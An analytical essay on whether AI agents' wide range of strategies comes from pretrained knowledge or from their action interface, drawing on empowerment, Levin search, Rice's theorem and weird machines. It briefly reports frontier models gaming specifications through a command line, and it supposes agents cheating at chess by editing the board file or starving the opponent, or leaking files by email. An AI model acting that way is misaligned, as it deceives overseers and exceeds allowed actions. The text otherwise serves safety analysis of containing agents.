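# Does an AI agent's open-ended range of strategies come from its knowledge or from its means of action?

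## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing what happened and acting again. Most of the agents now under discussion are built around a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text. The model takes a description of the situation and writes out the next step. The harness, the software around the model, carries out that step and returns the result. Some of these agents can approach a task in more ways than their designers could list beforehand. One explanation is that the model contains a great deal of knowledge about the world. Another is that the harness lets it do nearly anything a computer can do. These agents have both the knowledge and the means of action, so it is hard to tell which one produces their range of strategies.

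A chess program that receives a position and can only return a legal move has twenty options at the start of the game, and anyone who knows the rules can list them. An agent told to beat a chess engine on the same computer has far more options if it is given a shell, a text interface that runs any command typed into it. It can play moves, but it can also write a chess engine, download a stronger one, read the opponent's source code, use up the memory the opponent needs or edit the file that stores the position, and nobody could write a complete list. None of these extra options would exist without the shell, but a program with no knowledge of files, memory or engines could have access to the same shell for a very long time and never use any of them.

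We need a few terms to distinguish the two explanations. A strategy is a course of action for pursuing a goal, which may have many steps and depend on what the system observes along the way. The action interface is everything through which the system can affect something outside itself. It consists of primitive actions (single operations, such as one button press or one shell command), composition (the ways to combine them using sequence, conditions, loops and stored results) and reach (the parts of the world that the actions can read or change). The strategy space contains every strategy the system could in principle carry out through this interface. Model knowledge is what the system learned in training: facts, skills and expectations about what tends to work. The search budget is the number of candidate strategies the system can try or consider before it has to stop.

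Interfaces differ a lot in what they let an agent do. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a language model consults a chess engine through six tools. Three read the board or the engine's analysis, and three change the board. An illegal move produces only an error message and a chance to retry. These tools form a fixed tool menu, a finite list that the deployer chose, with a set format for each input. An open interface, such as a shell or a Python interpreter with file and network access, accepts arbitrary programs or commands. Both examples are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation, given unlimited time and memory.

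### The case for knowledge

According to the knowledge position, an agent's range of strategies is open-ended because of its pretrained world knowledge, and this makes language-model agents different in kind from earlier algorithms. On this view, a command is hardly an option for a system that cannot represent its effects.

The idea is much older than language models. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, proposed a Knowledge Principle: a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it brings to that task. Their main example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from spectral data. For the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about valence cut that to 14,715,814, and heuristics for reading mass spectra cut it to 1,284,792. Chemistry from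 first principles removed only about a sixth of those, leaving 1,074,648, and rules of thumb for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data then removed all but one. The order in which the knowledge was added affects this comparison, but the result fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's emphasis on the word "specific".

Two further claims in the same paper matter more for agents. The Well-Formedness Threshold is the minimum knowledge anyone needs even to formulate a task. The Breadth Hypothesis is that a problem solver in an unexpected situation has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy from a distant field. In the paper's example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, think of leaks in water pipes, or switch the circuit off and on. People find a similar ability striking in language-model agents, which seem to have something to try in situations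 nobody prepared them for.

In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao divides reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) into algorithm, environment and priors, which are what the learner knows before it starts. He recalls that OpenAI first focused on environments. It built a standard set of games, then two projects, World of Bits and Universe, that tried to turn the internet or the computer into a game. Its agents mastered the video game Dota but never came close to using a computer or navigating the web, and skill in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao argues that the agents lacked priors, which language pretraining later supplied.

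Yao uses a simple calculation to explain why a model gains from being free to reason in words before it acts, though he apologises for not fully making sense of the effect. If one of two boxes holds $1,000,000 and someone picks at random, the expected gain is $500,000. With n boxes it is $1,000,000/n, which approaches zero as empty boxes are added. If prior knowledge gives the person a probability p of picking the right box, however many there are, the expected gain stays at p × $1,000,000. The same arithmetic applies to shell commands, so an agent with no prior knowledge and a fixed search budget can do worse with a wider interface.

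This history is decent evidence for the knowledge position, but it is a poor experiment because algorithms, computing power and model size all changed between Universe and the later agents. Yao also describes a case where priors fell short. A text-game agent he built on GPT-2 needed millions of training steps for a single game and did not transfer to new ones. He credits the later success to the combination of pretraining and the added freedom to reason.

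### The case for the interface

The interface position starts from Dendral, whose candidate space contained all 42,867,912 structures before anyone added any chemical knowledge. That knowledge only removed candidates. If the same holds for agents, the interface determines the strategy space, and any search procedure using the same interface has the same space. A random number generator connected to a shell could in principle type every command sequence that the best language model could, so knowledge changes only how likely each sequence is.

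Herbert Simon gave the classic example of behaviour whose complexity comes from its surroundings. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first published in 1969), he describes an ant crossing a beach on a complicated path that bends around pebbles and slants up small dunes. His hypothesis is that the ant is quite simple and that the complexity lies mostly in the beach. Another small creature with a home in the same place might well follow a similar path, and so might a machine with a few rules such as "climb steep slopes at an angle". Simon then defends the same hypothesis for humans. By analogy, an AI agent that does endlessly varied things on a computer may be fairly simple, with most of the variety coming from the computer.

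The analogy is incomplete because Simon makes his claim only about a creature that adapts effectively to its surroundings in light of its goals. A wind-up toy on the same beach would get stuck at the first dune. The beach therefore explains the shape of the path only if something can cross it, and the dispute is about whether a search procedure without world knowledge can navigate a command shell.

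Simon also proposes counting the large store of information in people's memory as part of the environment rather than part of the organism. Applied to a language model, this would make nearly everything it learned in pretraining part of its environment, which would erase the difference between the two positions. This report instead counts what training left in the model as knowledge, and what the model must act to obtain as reach. For example, a chemistry handbook absorbed in training counts as knowledge, but the same handbook counts as reach if the model has to find it through a web search. This is a convention, and it is a little awkward when an agent writes notes to itself, but without some such distinction nobody could vary one factor while holding the other constant.

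Much of the disagreement depends on what it means for a system to "have" a strategy. If it means that the system can execute the strategy, the interface position is close to true by definition. If it means that the system has a realistic chance of finding the strategy within the search budget, knowledge matters too, and how much is an empirical question.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People often call the options of a shell agent unbounded, and they can mean quite different things by it.

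"Open-ended" may mean that the interface can express infinitely many strategies. A shell can, because a script can be of any length. This property is easy to have and is not worrying in itself. A program that prints whatever whole number the user asks for also has infinitely many outputs. Chess lacks the property under any rule that caps the length of a game, because with at most b legal moves per turn and at most T turns, there are no more than b^T complete games.

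People who call a range of strategies open-ended may mean that it is too large and too irregular for some observer to search. Irregularity matters as much as size, because a huge space with a simple pattern, such as bigger numbers always scoring higher, needs no searching. Open-endedness in this sense depends on the observer, so chess is open-ended for human beings whether or not it is finite.

"Open-ended" may also mean that nobody can set firm limits on what an agent can achieve. The rules of chess set some limits, since no sequence of legal moves can give one side ten queens or send an email. But even in chess some limits are unknown, because nobody has proved whether White can force a win. If an agent has a shell and a network connection, there is hardly any outcome on a connected machine that we can safely rule out.

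Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, calls a domain "rich" when it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies and when its known mechanics do not let us set absolute bounds on what can happen or be achieved. A rich domain does not have to be infinite. He thinks almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world are connected to many others. For example, a player at a physical chessboard can bribe the referee or switch the pieces while the opponent looks away.

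Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies this even to tic-tac-toe. A program that plays perfectly can do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, but only as long as it cannot, for example, use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the opponent. This deliberately far-fetched example shows the difference between the declared interface (the actions the designer listed) and the effective interface (everything the system can in fact cause through them). A claim that an agent has a narrow strategy space is about the effective interface, though people usually check only the declared one.

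The three meanings refer to the interface, the mechanics of the domain and the intelligence of the observer, but not to what the agent knows. This counts in favor of the interface position, at least when the subject is the space itself.

### Two ways to be surprised

The agent's knowledge becomes relevant when we ask why its behaviour surprises us. Arbital calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when we cannot hold its strategies in our heads in advance. The standard case is an agent that is smarter than we are. For example, anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play chess at least as well as it did. But in a rich domain, an agent that is less able than we are overall can also surprise us, by searching a part of the space that people handle badly. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

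In "strong" cognitive uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we lack and uses them to form strategies that we would not recognise as good even if we saw them beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century could understand the idea of cooling a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but if shown a sketch of an air conditioner without explanation, they would have no reason to think it would work.

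The two cases match the two positions fairly well. An agent that surprises us by searching elsewhere needs a rich domain, a way to act in it and some budget, and the interface position says these are enough. An agent that surprises us with facts we didn't know needs those facts. The match is imperfect because the facts need not come from pretraining; a system can also discover them through its own actions. Also, someone already knew most of what a language model learned from text, so its knowledge may be strongly uncontainable for the person who deployed it but ordinary to a specialist.

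### Open-endedness in the technical sense

"Open-ended" has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with having a large strategy space. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if the sequence of things it produces is novel and learnable. In this definition, ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting the item at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The sequence is novel if every future item is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict from the same history: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if a longer history makes each item easier to predict: for t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

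Open-endedness requires more than a large number of possibilities. A television showing random noise can display an enormous number of pictures, but once an observer has learned that the noise is uniform, nothing it shows is new. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new distributions, the output is novel again but no longer learnable, because earlier distributions don't help the observer predict the next one.

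AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended under this definition when the sequence is the successive versions of its play during training, although the rules never changed and its only action was to place a stone. Hughes and colleagues say the rules made the search for new play tractable. The foundation models of 2024 do not count, because they learned from fixed datasets that an observer could eventually learn too, though Hughes and colleagues allow that material placed in a model's context might change this. The definition therefore applies to a stream of output over time, as some observer sees it, whereas a strategy space is a set of possibilities that exists whether or not the system ever uses them. An agent typing at random in a shell would have a vast strategy space but would fail the test in the same way as the noisy television.

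### Four combinations

If knowledge and interface can vary separately, there should be systems of all four kinds.

AlphaZero has a closed interface and little knowledge of the world. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of each game and trained it by having it play against itself. It then lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, while examining about 80 thousand positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. By then it knew a lot about chess but nothing else. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

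A language model limited to a fixed menu of actions has the knowledge without the open interface. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) allowed models only to see the board, list the legal moves and make a move. The strongest model rated there reached an Elo of about 758, well below a competent club player. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), models chose among candidate moves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's games against Stockfish at a setting of Elo 2200 ended with a median evaluation of zero, a level position. The newer models played much better, but they could still change the board only by making a legal move.

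Language-model agents with a command line have both broad knowledge and broad means of action. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that every frontier model they tested sometimes took unintended routes to a high score, including in a setting with a command line.

Agents with little knowledge and an open interface would do the most to settle the question, but good examples are scarce. The agents that OpenAI trained from scratch in Universe and World of Bits come close, though those environments presented the computer as a game and probably gave the agents less reach than a real shell. Genetic programming, which varies programs and selects them by their scores on test cases, can have Turing-complete composition, but its programs usually act on little beyond those tests.

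| | Closed interface | Open interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Little world knowledge** | AlphaZero, limited to legal moves | Agents trained from scratch in OpenAI's Universe (an approximate fit) |
| **Much world knowledge** | A language model limited to the three actions of *LLM CHESS* | A language-model agent with a command line |

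## What an action interface allows

An interface can be open in its primitive actions, in how those actions can be combined, or in its reach, and closed in the other respects, so our earlier division into closed and open interfaces was too simple. Each kind of openness gives an agent something different.

Suppose an agent can write one message, in any wording, to a log file that nobody reads. It has a practically unlimited number of primitive actions, but it can't combine them and they affect nothing except the log. An agent with a Python interpreter but no files or network can combine actions into programs of any complexity, but they change nothing outside the interpreter. An agent with a single button that sends a fixed flood warning to every phone in a country has one action and nothing to combine it with, yet that action reaches millions of people.

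Researchers who build language-model agents already draw part of this distinction. Agents usually act by filling in a fixed format, and *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* proposes that they write Python code instead. According to the paper, the usual arrangement limits agents to the scope of pre-defined tools and leaves them unable to compose several tools. The scope of the tools restricts both the primitive actions and their reach. Python itself lets agents compose tools, but whether it also widens their reach depends on where the interpreter runs and what it can access.

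### Counting strategies

Suppose a fixed tool menu has ten tools that take no inputs, and the agent gets five steps. There are 10^5, or 100,000, possible sequences of tool calls, and a computer can list them all in well under a second.

However, this count leaves out strategies that depend on what the agent observes along the way. If every call returns either "success" or "failure", the agent can plan a second step for each result of the first, a third step for each pair of results, and so on. A complete plan for five calls then specifies 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices, so even ten tools allow 10^31 possible plans, too many to list. But any single run follows one of only 20^5, or 3.2 million, paths (ten tools with two results each, five times over), which is few enough to check for what could go wrong.

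Free text increases the number of options much more. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a tool has one text field that holds 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the agent can send 50,000^100 different messages, or about 10^470. With the menu of ten tools, the agent would need 470 steps to produce as many sequences. Most of the possible text messages are gibberish and many of the rest are paraphrases of each other, so the number of different actions depends on the recipient. If the receiving program only checks whether the message contains the word "yes", the agent has two actions. A human reader can respond to far more of the differences between messages.

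All of these counts are finite because the number of steps or tokens is fixed. Loops remove that bound. "Check the inbox every minute and answer whatever arrives" is a very short program, but it can lead to an unlimited number of actions. Most harnesses have a time limit, which makes the count finite again, though there are usually still far too many possibilities to list.

Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *DynaSaur*, describe this contrast formally. A conventional agent chooses from a fixed, finite set of actions, A. Their agent instead proposes a program from A*, a potentially infinite set of programs in a general-purpose language. They accept that a fixed set works well in closed, narrow environments. In more realistic settings, they argue, it restricts what the agent can plan and do, and listing and implementing the actions takes people a lot of effort.

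The agent acts by writing Python, which was chosen because it is general enough for many tasks and makes it easy to combine existing actions. The agent can also store a function it has written and call it again later. Something that took thirty lines of code the first time then takes one, so the agent adds to its primitive actions by combining existing ones.

The size of A* does not determine what its programs can affect. In DynaSaur, they can act on the operating system and the internet, but the same infinite set of programs could affect almost nothing outside a sealed interpreter if it ran inside one.

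### Combining a short list of tools

Combining tools can matter even when they are few and simple. An agent that can read private files and send email can leak every file it can read. It couldn't do this with only the file-reading tool, or with only the email tool if it had never seen the files.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents dependencies between capabilities as rules of the form (S, T), meaning that an agent with all the capabilities in S also gets those in T. In the paper's example of booking a trip to Paris, an agent starts with two capabilities, interpreting the request and looking up the user's profile, and eight rules bring the total to twelve. The last capability, a discounted package, becomes available only when the agent can book a flight, book a hotel and arrange insurance. Spera proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden capability together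 when neither can reach it alone. The smallest such case needs three capabilities and one rule.

The paper acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have known about this kind of problem for decades. Its empirical contribution is the finding that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use contained at least one dependency of this joint kind. This suggests that joint dependencies are common in ordinary tasks, but it doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. The paper comes from a single author at a company that holds a provisional patent on the method, so independent confirmation would be useful.

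When the list of rules is finite, a computer can easily work out everything the agent could do. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the resulting capabilities and repeats until nothing new appears. This takes at most as many rounds as there are capabilities. A deployer with a fixed tool menu can therefore get an answer, though it is only as accurate as the list of rules. No such procedure works in general for an agent that writes its own programs.

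### Why Turing-completeness settles less than it seems to

A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one symbol, writes a symbol, moves one place left or right and changes its internal state. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other, and an interface is Turing-complete if programs written in it can simulate any Turing machine. Turing-completeness concerns only what can be computed, so it does not by itself make an agent's options unlimited.

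*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that a language model with an external memory can be computationally universal. A deterministic language model that reads inputs of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, so it cannot perform some computations. Schuurmans connected such a model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory that stores values under names. A simple loop fetches the next prompt from memory, fills in any stored values it refers to, and passes it to the model. The loop then searches the model's output for instructions such as "store 1 in this location", carries them out, and repeats. Schuurmans deliberately kept the software around the model weak, so that the software alone could not account for the result.

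The prompts made this system simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, a 0 under the reading head means "write 0, move right, go to state B", while a 1 means "write 1, move right, stay in state A". The model had to produce the correct output for at most thirty combinations of state and symbol, which Schuurmans could check one by one. Nobody retrained the model, and nothing else it had learned from its training text contributed to the simulation.

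A follow-up paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), shows that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine even without external memory or any other tools, if it can keep writing for as long as necessary and use its earlier output as memory.

Schuurmans's system can in principle compute anything that any computer can, but it changes only its own memory. It could calculate the best move in every chess position without being able to move a piece on a board. A single unrestricted web request, by contrast, involves hardly any computation but can publish a message, place an order or start a program on a rented computer.

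The rented computer also shows that reach can make up for missing composition. If an agent with no interpreter of its own can reach a system that accepts programs, it can use that system's interpreter. The reverse isn't true, because no amount of computation in a sealed interpreter produces a network connection unless the seal has a flaw.

The term "Turing-complete" also needs care because real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking none of them is Turing-complete. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien (2017) treats all real software as finite-state machines with a very large number of states. He objects to the popular practice of demonstrating an attack by showing that the attacker has gained Turing-complete computation. He asks instead whether the attacker can violate a security property, such as "nobody gets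 the secret without the password". The same question seems right for agents, since an interface can be far from Turing-complete and still let an agent do something terrible.

### What nobody can check in advance

Turing-completeness matters to anyone who supervises an agent because of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

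No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will at some point send an email. Suppose one could. For any program P that only calculates, we could write a new program that runs P and then sends an email. The new program sends its email if and only if P finishes, so we could use the algorithm to determine whether P ever finishes. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

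This obstacle is narrower than it may appear. A person can still understand a particular ten-line script. An imperfect checker can also be safe if it rejects every program it can't prove harmless, though it will then reject many harmless ones too. If the harness stops every program after one minute, a supervisor can in principle run the program in an exact copy of its surroundings and see what it does. This is hard to do for a program that uses the internet, because the copy would have to include the internet.

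Limiting reach is often simpler. Rice's theorem does not apply to a property that no program has. If the interpreter has no route to a mail server, no program running in it can send an email, which is clear without analysing any code. This is a strong argument for considering reach separately from composition, because with closed reach a deployer can know some firm limits on an agent's behaviour even when the agent can write any program.

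### Measuring an interface in bits

The counts of sequences above have an obvious weakness: different sequences can have the same effect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that corrects for this. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, in the sense of Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If A stands for the actions over the next n steps and S for the sensor reading afterwards, empowerment is

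E = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the agent's actions. The difference is how much information the reading carries about the actions. If a switch turns a lamp on or off at random whichever way the agent flips it, the reading carries no information about the flip, and empowerment is zero.

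The formula uses the best possible distribution over actions, p(a), regardless of what the agent tends to do, so the agent's habits, goals and skill at choosing don't affect the result. This makes empowerment a natural measure for the interface position. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also interprets empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment.

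When every action has one definite result, an agent's empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field. Four tools with four different outcomes give the agent log2 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the tools have the same outcome, only three outcomes remain, and the agent has log2 3, or about 1.58 bits.

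Their maze example shows how misleading a count of action sequences can be. An agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, so it has 5^5 = 3,125 sequences of five actions. But those sequences can take it at most five squares away, so even without walls it can end up on at most 61 squares. That is just under 6 bits, whereas 3,125 distinct outcomes would give 11.6. The text field with 10^470 messages would give about 1,561 bits if every message had its own visible effect, but only 1 bit if the receiving program just checks for the word "yes".

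### What empowerment leaves out

Empowerment ignores the value of outcomes, which is a serious gap when judging how dangerous an interface is. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature that can produce a flash of light in the dark. If the creature can see the flash, the flash counts towards empowerment, whether or not it is useful. By the same logic, an agent that can either delete a hospital's records or leave them alone has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as an agent that can either turn on a light or leave it off.

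The measure also excludes effects that the agent can't perceive. In another example from Klyubin and colleagues, a neurosurgeon can see that a person is able to make a particular neuron fire, but the neuron adds nothing to that person's empowerment if the person never perceives a result. They chose this deliberately because they wanted a measure that an organism could use from its own point of view. As a result, an agent that sends emails and never sees a reply may have a large effect on the world but no empowerment. Someone interested in safety would have to replace the agent's sensors with a list of things that other people care about.

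Klyubin and colleagues also assumed that the agent chooses all n actions in advance. This poorly describes an agent that reads an error message and tries something else. Later researchers have developed versions with feedback. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses one in which every action may depend on everything that has happened so far. The paper still uses the policy that maximises the formula only to score a situation, not to predict behaviour.

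Empowerment still depends on what the agent knows about its current situation. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, but on half of all days, chosen at random, someone swaps the buttons. An agent that can't tell which kind of day it is has no control over the lamp, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that can tell has 1 bit of empowerment. Salge and colleagues give the general result that empowerment averaged over situations is at least as high for an agent that can tell those situations apart as for one that can't. The buttons are the same in both cases, so empowerment measures an interface independently of knowledge only after we have specified what the agent knows about its current situation.

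Two recent papers draw similar distinctions. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. An agent that doesn't know what a command does could have high objective empowerment but low subjective empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures "effective empowerment", the information that passes from actions to later states when a language model acts as it normally would. Effective empowerment depends on the model and its prompt as well as on the tools. For the same actions and outcomes, it can't exceed the capacity, the maximum over all ways of acting.

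The gap between the two doesn't quite measure what knowledge has to add. An agent that knows the right tool and uses it every time does the same thing in every run, so its actions carry no information and its effective empowerment is zero. The paper's argument for using the measure as a proxy for ability also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the possible outcomes, which is rarely true of a particular task. Empowerment can measure how many outcomes are available, but we need something else to predict whether an agent will find the one it wants.

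### Declared and effective interfaces

All these measures depend on our knowing what the actions do, but the effective interface may be much larger than the declared one. For example, if a "calculator" tool passes its input to a full Python interpreter, the agent can run any Python code. Undeclared capabilities can also be found without an attacker. An evolutionary search once turned a circuit into a radio, although nobody had specified one.

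Security researchers have the best theory of how this happens, which they call a "weird machine". According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term originally referred to attacks in which someone finds a machine hidden inside a piece of software and programs it with carefully designed inputs.

Dullien's version starts with the machine the programmer intended, which has a set of states and inputs that move it from one state to another. A general-purpose processor has to imitate this machine. The processor has vastly more possible states than the imitation needs. Most of them correspond to nothing in the design, and Dullien calls these "weird states". A programming error or a hardware fault can put the processor into one of them. The program then responds to inputs as before, but its responses now transform states the programmer never considered, so each further input works like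 an instruction for a new computer that nobody designed.

In this account, sending input to a program always amounts to programming it. Normally this is harmless, because the inputs can only lead to intended states. Once the processor is in a weird state, nobody knows in advance how many states the same inputs can reach or how much computation they can trigger. We can therefore learn very little about the effective interface from a list of permitted inputs.

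Dullien also shows that a program's effective interface depends on how it is implemented. He describes two versions of a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. Both behave identically when nothing goes wrong, so they have the same declared interface. He then supposes that an attacker can change one bit of the server's memory, once. If the server keeps its data in linked lists, where each entry contains the location of the next, the attacker can obtain someone else's secret. If it uses a plain table, Dullien proves that changing the bit helps the attacker no more than 10,000 additional ordinary interactions would, which is very little help in guessing one of about four billion passwords. The proof also shows that a designer can sometimes firmly limit the effective interface, at least for a tiny program and a specific kind of fault.

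The video game Super Mario World is a well-documented example of a weird machine. Its declared interface is a controller with buttons that make a character run and jump. In January 2014, *Submission #4156*, by a player known as Masterjun (2014), described a sequence of button presses that makes the game run arbitrary programs. For roughly the first 100 seconds, the presses arrange objects in the game in a particular way. An error in the game then causes the processor to read the state of the controllers as program code, so the player can write software by pressing buttons.

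Masterjun used this to add the games Pong and Snake. Hackaday's *Teaching Mario to Play Pong and Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* (2014) reported that the demonstration ran live on a real Super Nintendo console with an unmodified cartridge. A device pressed the buttons because no human could do it fast enough. Each controller supplies 16 bits per reading, so with eight controllers read three times per frame, the device could send 48 bytes per frame, or about 2,900 bytes per second.

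The primitive actions in Super Mario World, button presses, stayed the same throughout. Composition expanded from moving a character around to writing any program that fits in the console's memory. Reach grew from the objects in the game to the whole console, but no further, because the console had no network connection. The game came out in 1990, so for about two decades this strategy was available to anyone who had enough controllers and could press the buttons fast enough. Then people who knew in detail how the game used the console's memory worked out which buttons to press.

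## How knowledge lowers the cost of finding a strategy

The button presses that turn Super Mario World into Pong would have worked in 1990, but nobody would have found them by pressing buttons at random. Suppose only one yes-or-no choice per second matters during the 100 seconds of preparation. A random player then succeeds about once in 2^100 attempts, or roughly 10^30. A player with the same controller who knows how the game uses memory can ignore nearly all of those possibilities.

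One way to divide the credit is to say that the interface determines which strategies an agent can carry out, and knowledge determines how likely the agent is to try each one. If an agent tries a strategy with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it tries the strategy at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the interface excludes the strategy, p is zero, and more knowledge or more attempts won't help. If the interface allows the strategy but p is one in a trillion, an agent limited to a million attempts has about a one-in-a-million chance of trying it, so the open interface is of little use.

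### Levin's universal search

The standard theoretical baseline for searching without knowledge is an algorithm that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. It applies to problems where a program can check a proposed answer, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. It works as follows:

1. Choose a language in which every program is a string of bits and no complete program is the beginning of another. If each program of l bits gets a share of 2^−l, the shares then add up to at most 1.
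2. In phase k, run every program of up to k bits for 2^(k−l) steps, where l is its length. Shorter programs get more time, and the whole phase takes at most 2^k steps.
3. When a program produces an answer, check it, and count the checking as part of that program's time. Stop if the answer is correct.
4. If the phase ends without a correct answer, begin the next one, which has twice as many steps.

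If a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, it gets enough time in the first phase k where 2^(k−l) is at least t. All the phases through that one take fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps in total. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the bound as 2^l × t, leaving out the constant. The search time depends on the program's running time as well as its length, so finding a 30-bit program that runs for a million steps takes about as many steps as finding a 40-bit program that runs for a thousand.

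No other method can beat this search on every problem by more than a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* remarks that the factor 2^l "somewhat limits the applicability" of the search. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, notes that every wasted bit in the description of a program doubles the time, but he doubts that the constant has to be huge. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet people prove theorems, so he thinks we must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing, though he admits that this is only a feeling. If he is right, some of what makes a good agent may be a general talent for guessing rather than a stock of facts. The term "model knowledge" covers both here.

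### What knowledge is worth in bits

Suppose the best strategy for a task is a 40-bit program. An agent without knowledge that draws 40-bit programs at random needs 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, draws on average to find it. At one draw per second, a plausible speed for shell commands, this takes about 35,000 years. If a language model instead proposes the same program with probability 1 in 1,000, it needs about 1,000 draws on average, or 17 minutes. Since log2 1,000 is about 10, the model in effect cuts the program from 40 bits to about 10.

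The 1,000 draws are an average. The chance of success within 1,000 draws is 63%, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. Fast hardware can also replace knowledge when trials are quick. A computer that tests a million programs per second would get through all 1.1 trillion in under two weeks, but trials that require emailing strangers and waiting for replies can't be run at that speed.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, generalise this calculation by replacing Levin's 2^l with 1/m, where m is the probability that the system assigns to the right program. Levin's search is the special case in which m = 2^−l. Search time is then at most proportional to the program's running time divided by m. They also prove that the most training can reduce search time, measured in bits, is the length of the shortest description of the solution minus the length of the shortest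 description for someone who already has the training data. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the theorem explains where the reduction comes from but doesn't predict its size for a real model. Under their theory, brute force works as well as learning if time doesn't matter.

In their analysis, the harness also has a role in the search. An agent that repeatedly draws a program and runs it to the end can have an infinite expected running time, because a few programs run for an extremely long time. Something has to cut off slow attempts and divide the time among several candidates.

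One simplification in the 40-bit example is that it ignores how many programs can carry out the same strategy. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that a language model assigns probabilities to source texts, and that two texts computing the same function can have different probabilities. The chance of drawing a program that works is therefore the total probability of all the texts that carry out the strategy. If about a thousand of the 40-bit programs work, blind search needs only about a billion draws.

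The example also assumes that the agent learns nothing from a failed attempt. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) studies searches in which each candidate receives a score, and defines the "coupling width" as the largest number of choices that must all change together before the score changes. In one family of problems, the program contains k unknown binary choices in blocks of κ, and the best possible search needs 1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2 queries on average. For 40 choices, this is about 550 billion queries if the choices count only when all are right, 2,047 if they count in blocks of ten, and 21 if each counts separately. An informative score can therefore save as much search as a great deal of knowledge, and it comes from the task rather than the agent.

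Silva also proves that each bit of structure someone builds into a search removes at most one bit of the search that remains, which he calls a conservation law. The proof has strict conditions, including that exactly one program is right and that the score shows only whether a candidate is that program. He doesn't prove the law for language models. If it also applied to them, the model in the example would have brought at least 30 bits of relevant information from its training, and no clever prompt could have shortened the search that much without such information.

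Widening an agent's interface makes a strategy harder to find. *MADIL* (2025) describes a program-search system for the visual puzzles of the ARC benchmark. On one set of tasks, the best solution it found was 17 steps deep on average. If new primitive actions double the options at every step, the number of 17-step candidates grows by a factor of 131,072, and an agent needs another 17 bits of knowledge or feedback to narrow them to the original number.

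### When knowledge makes a strategy harder to find

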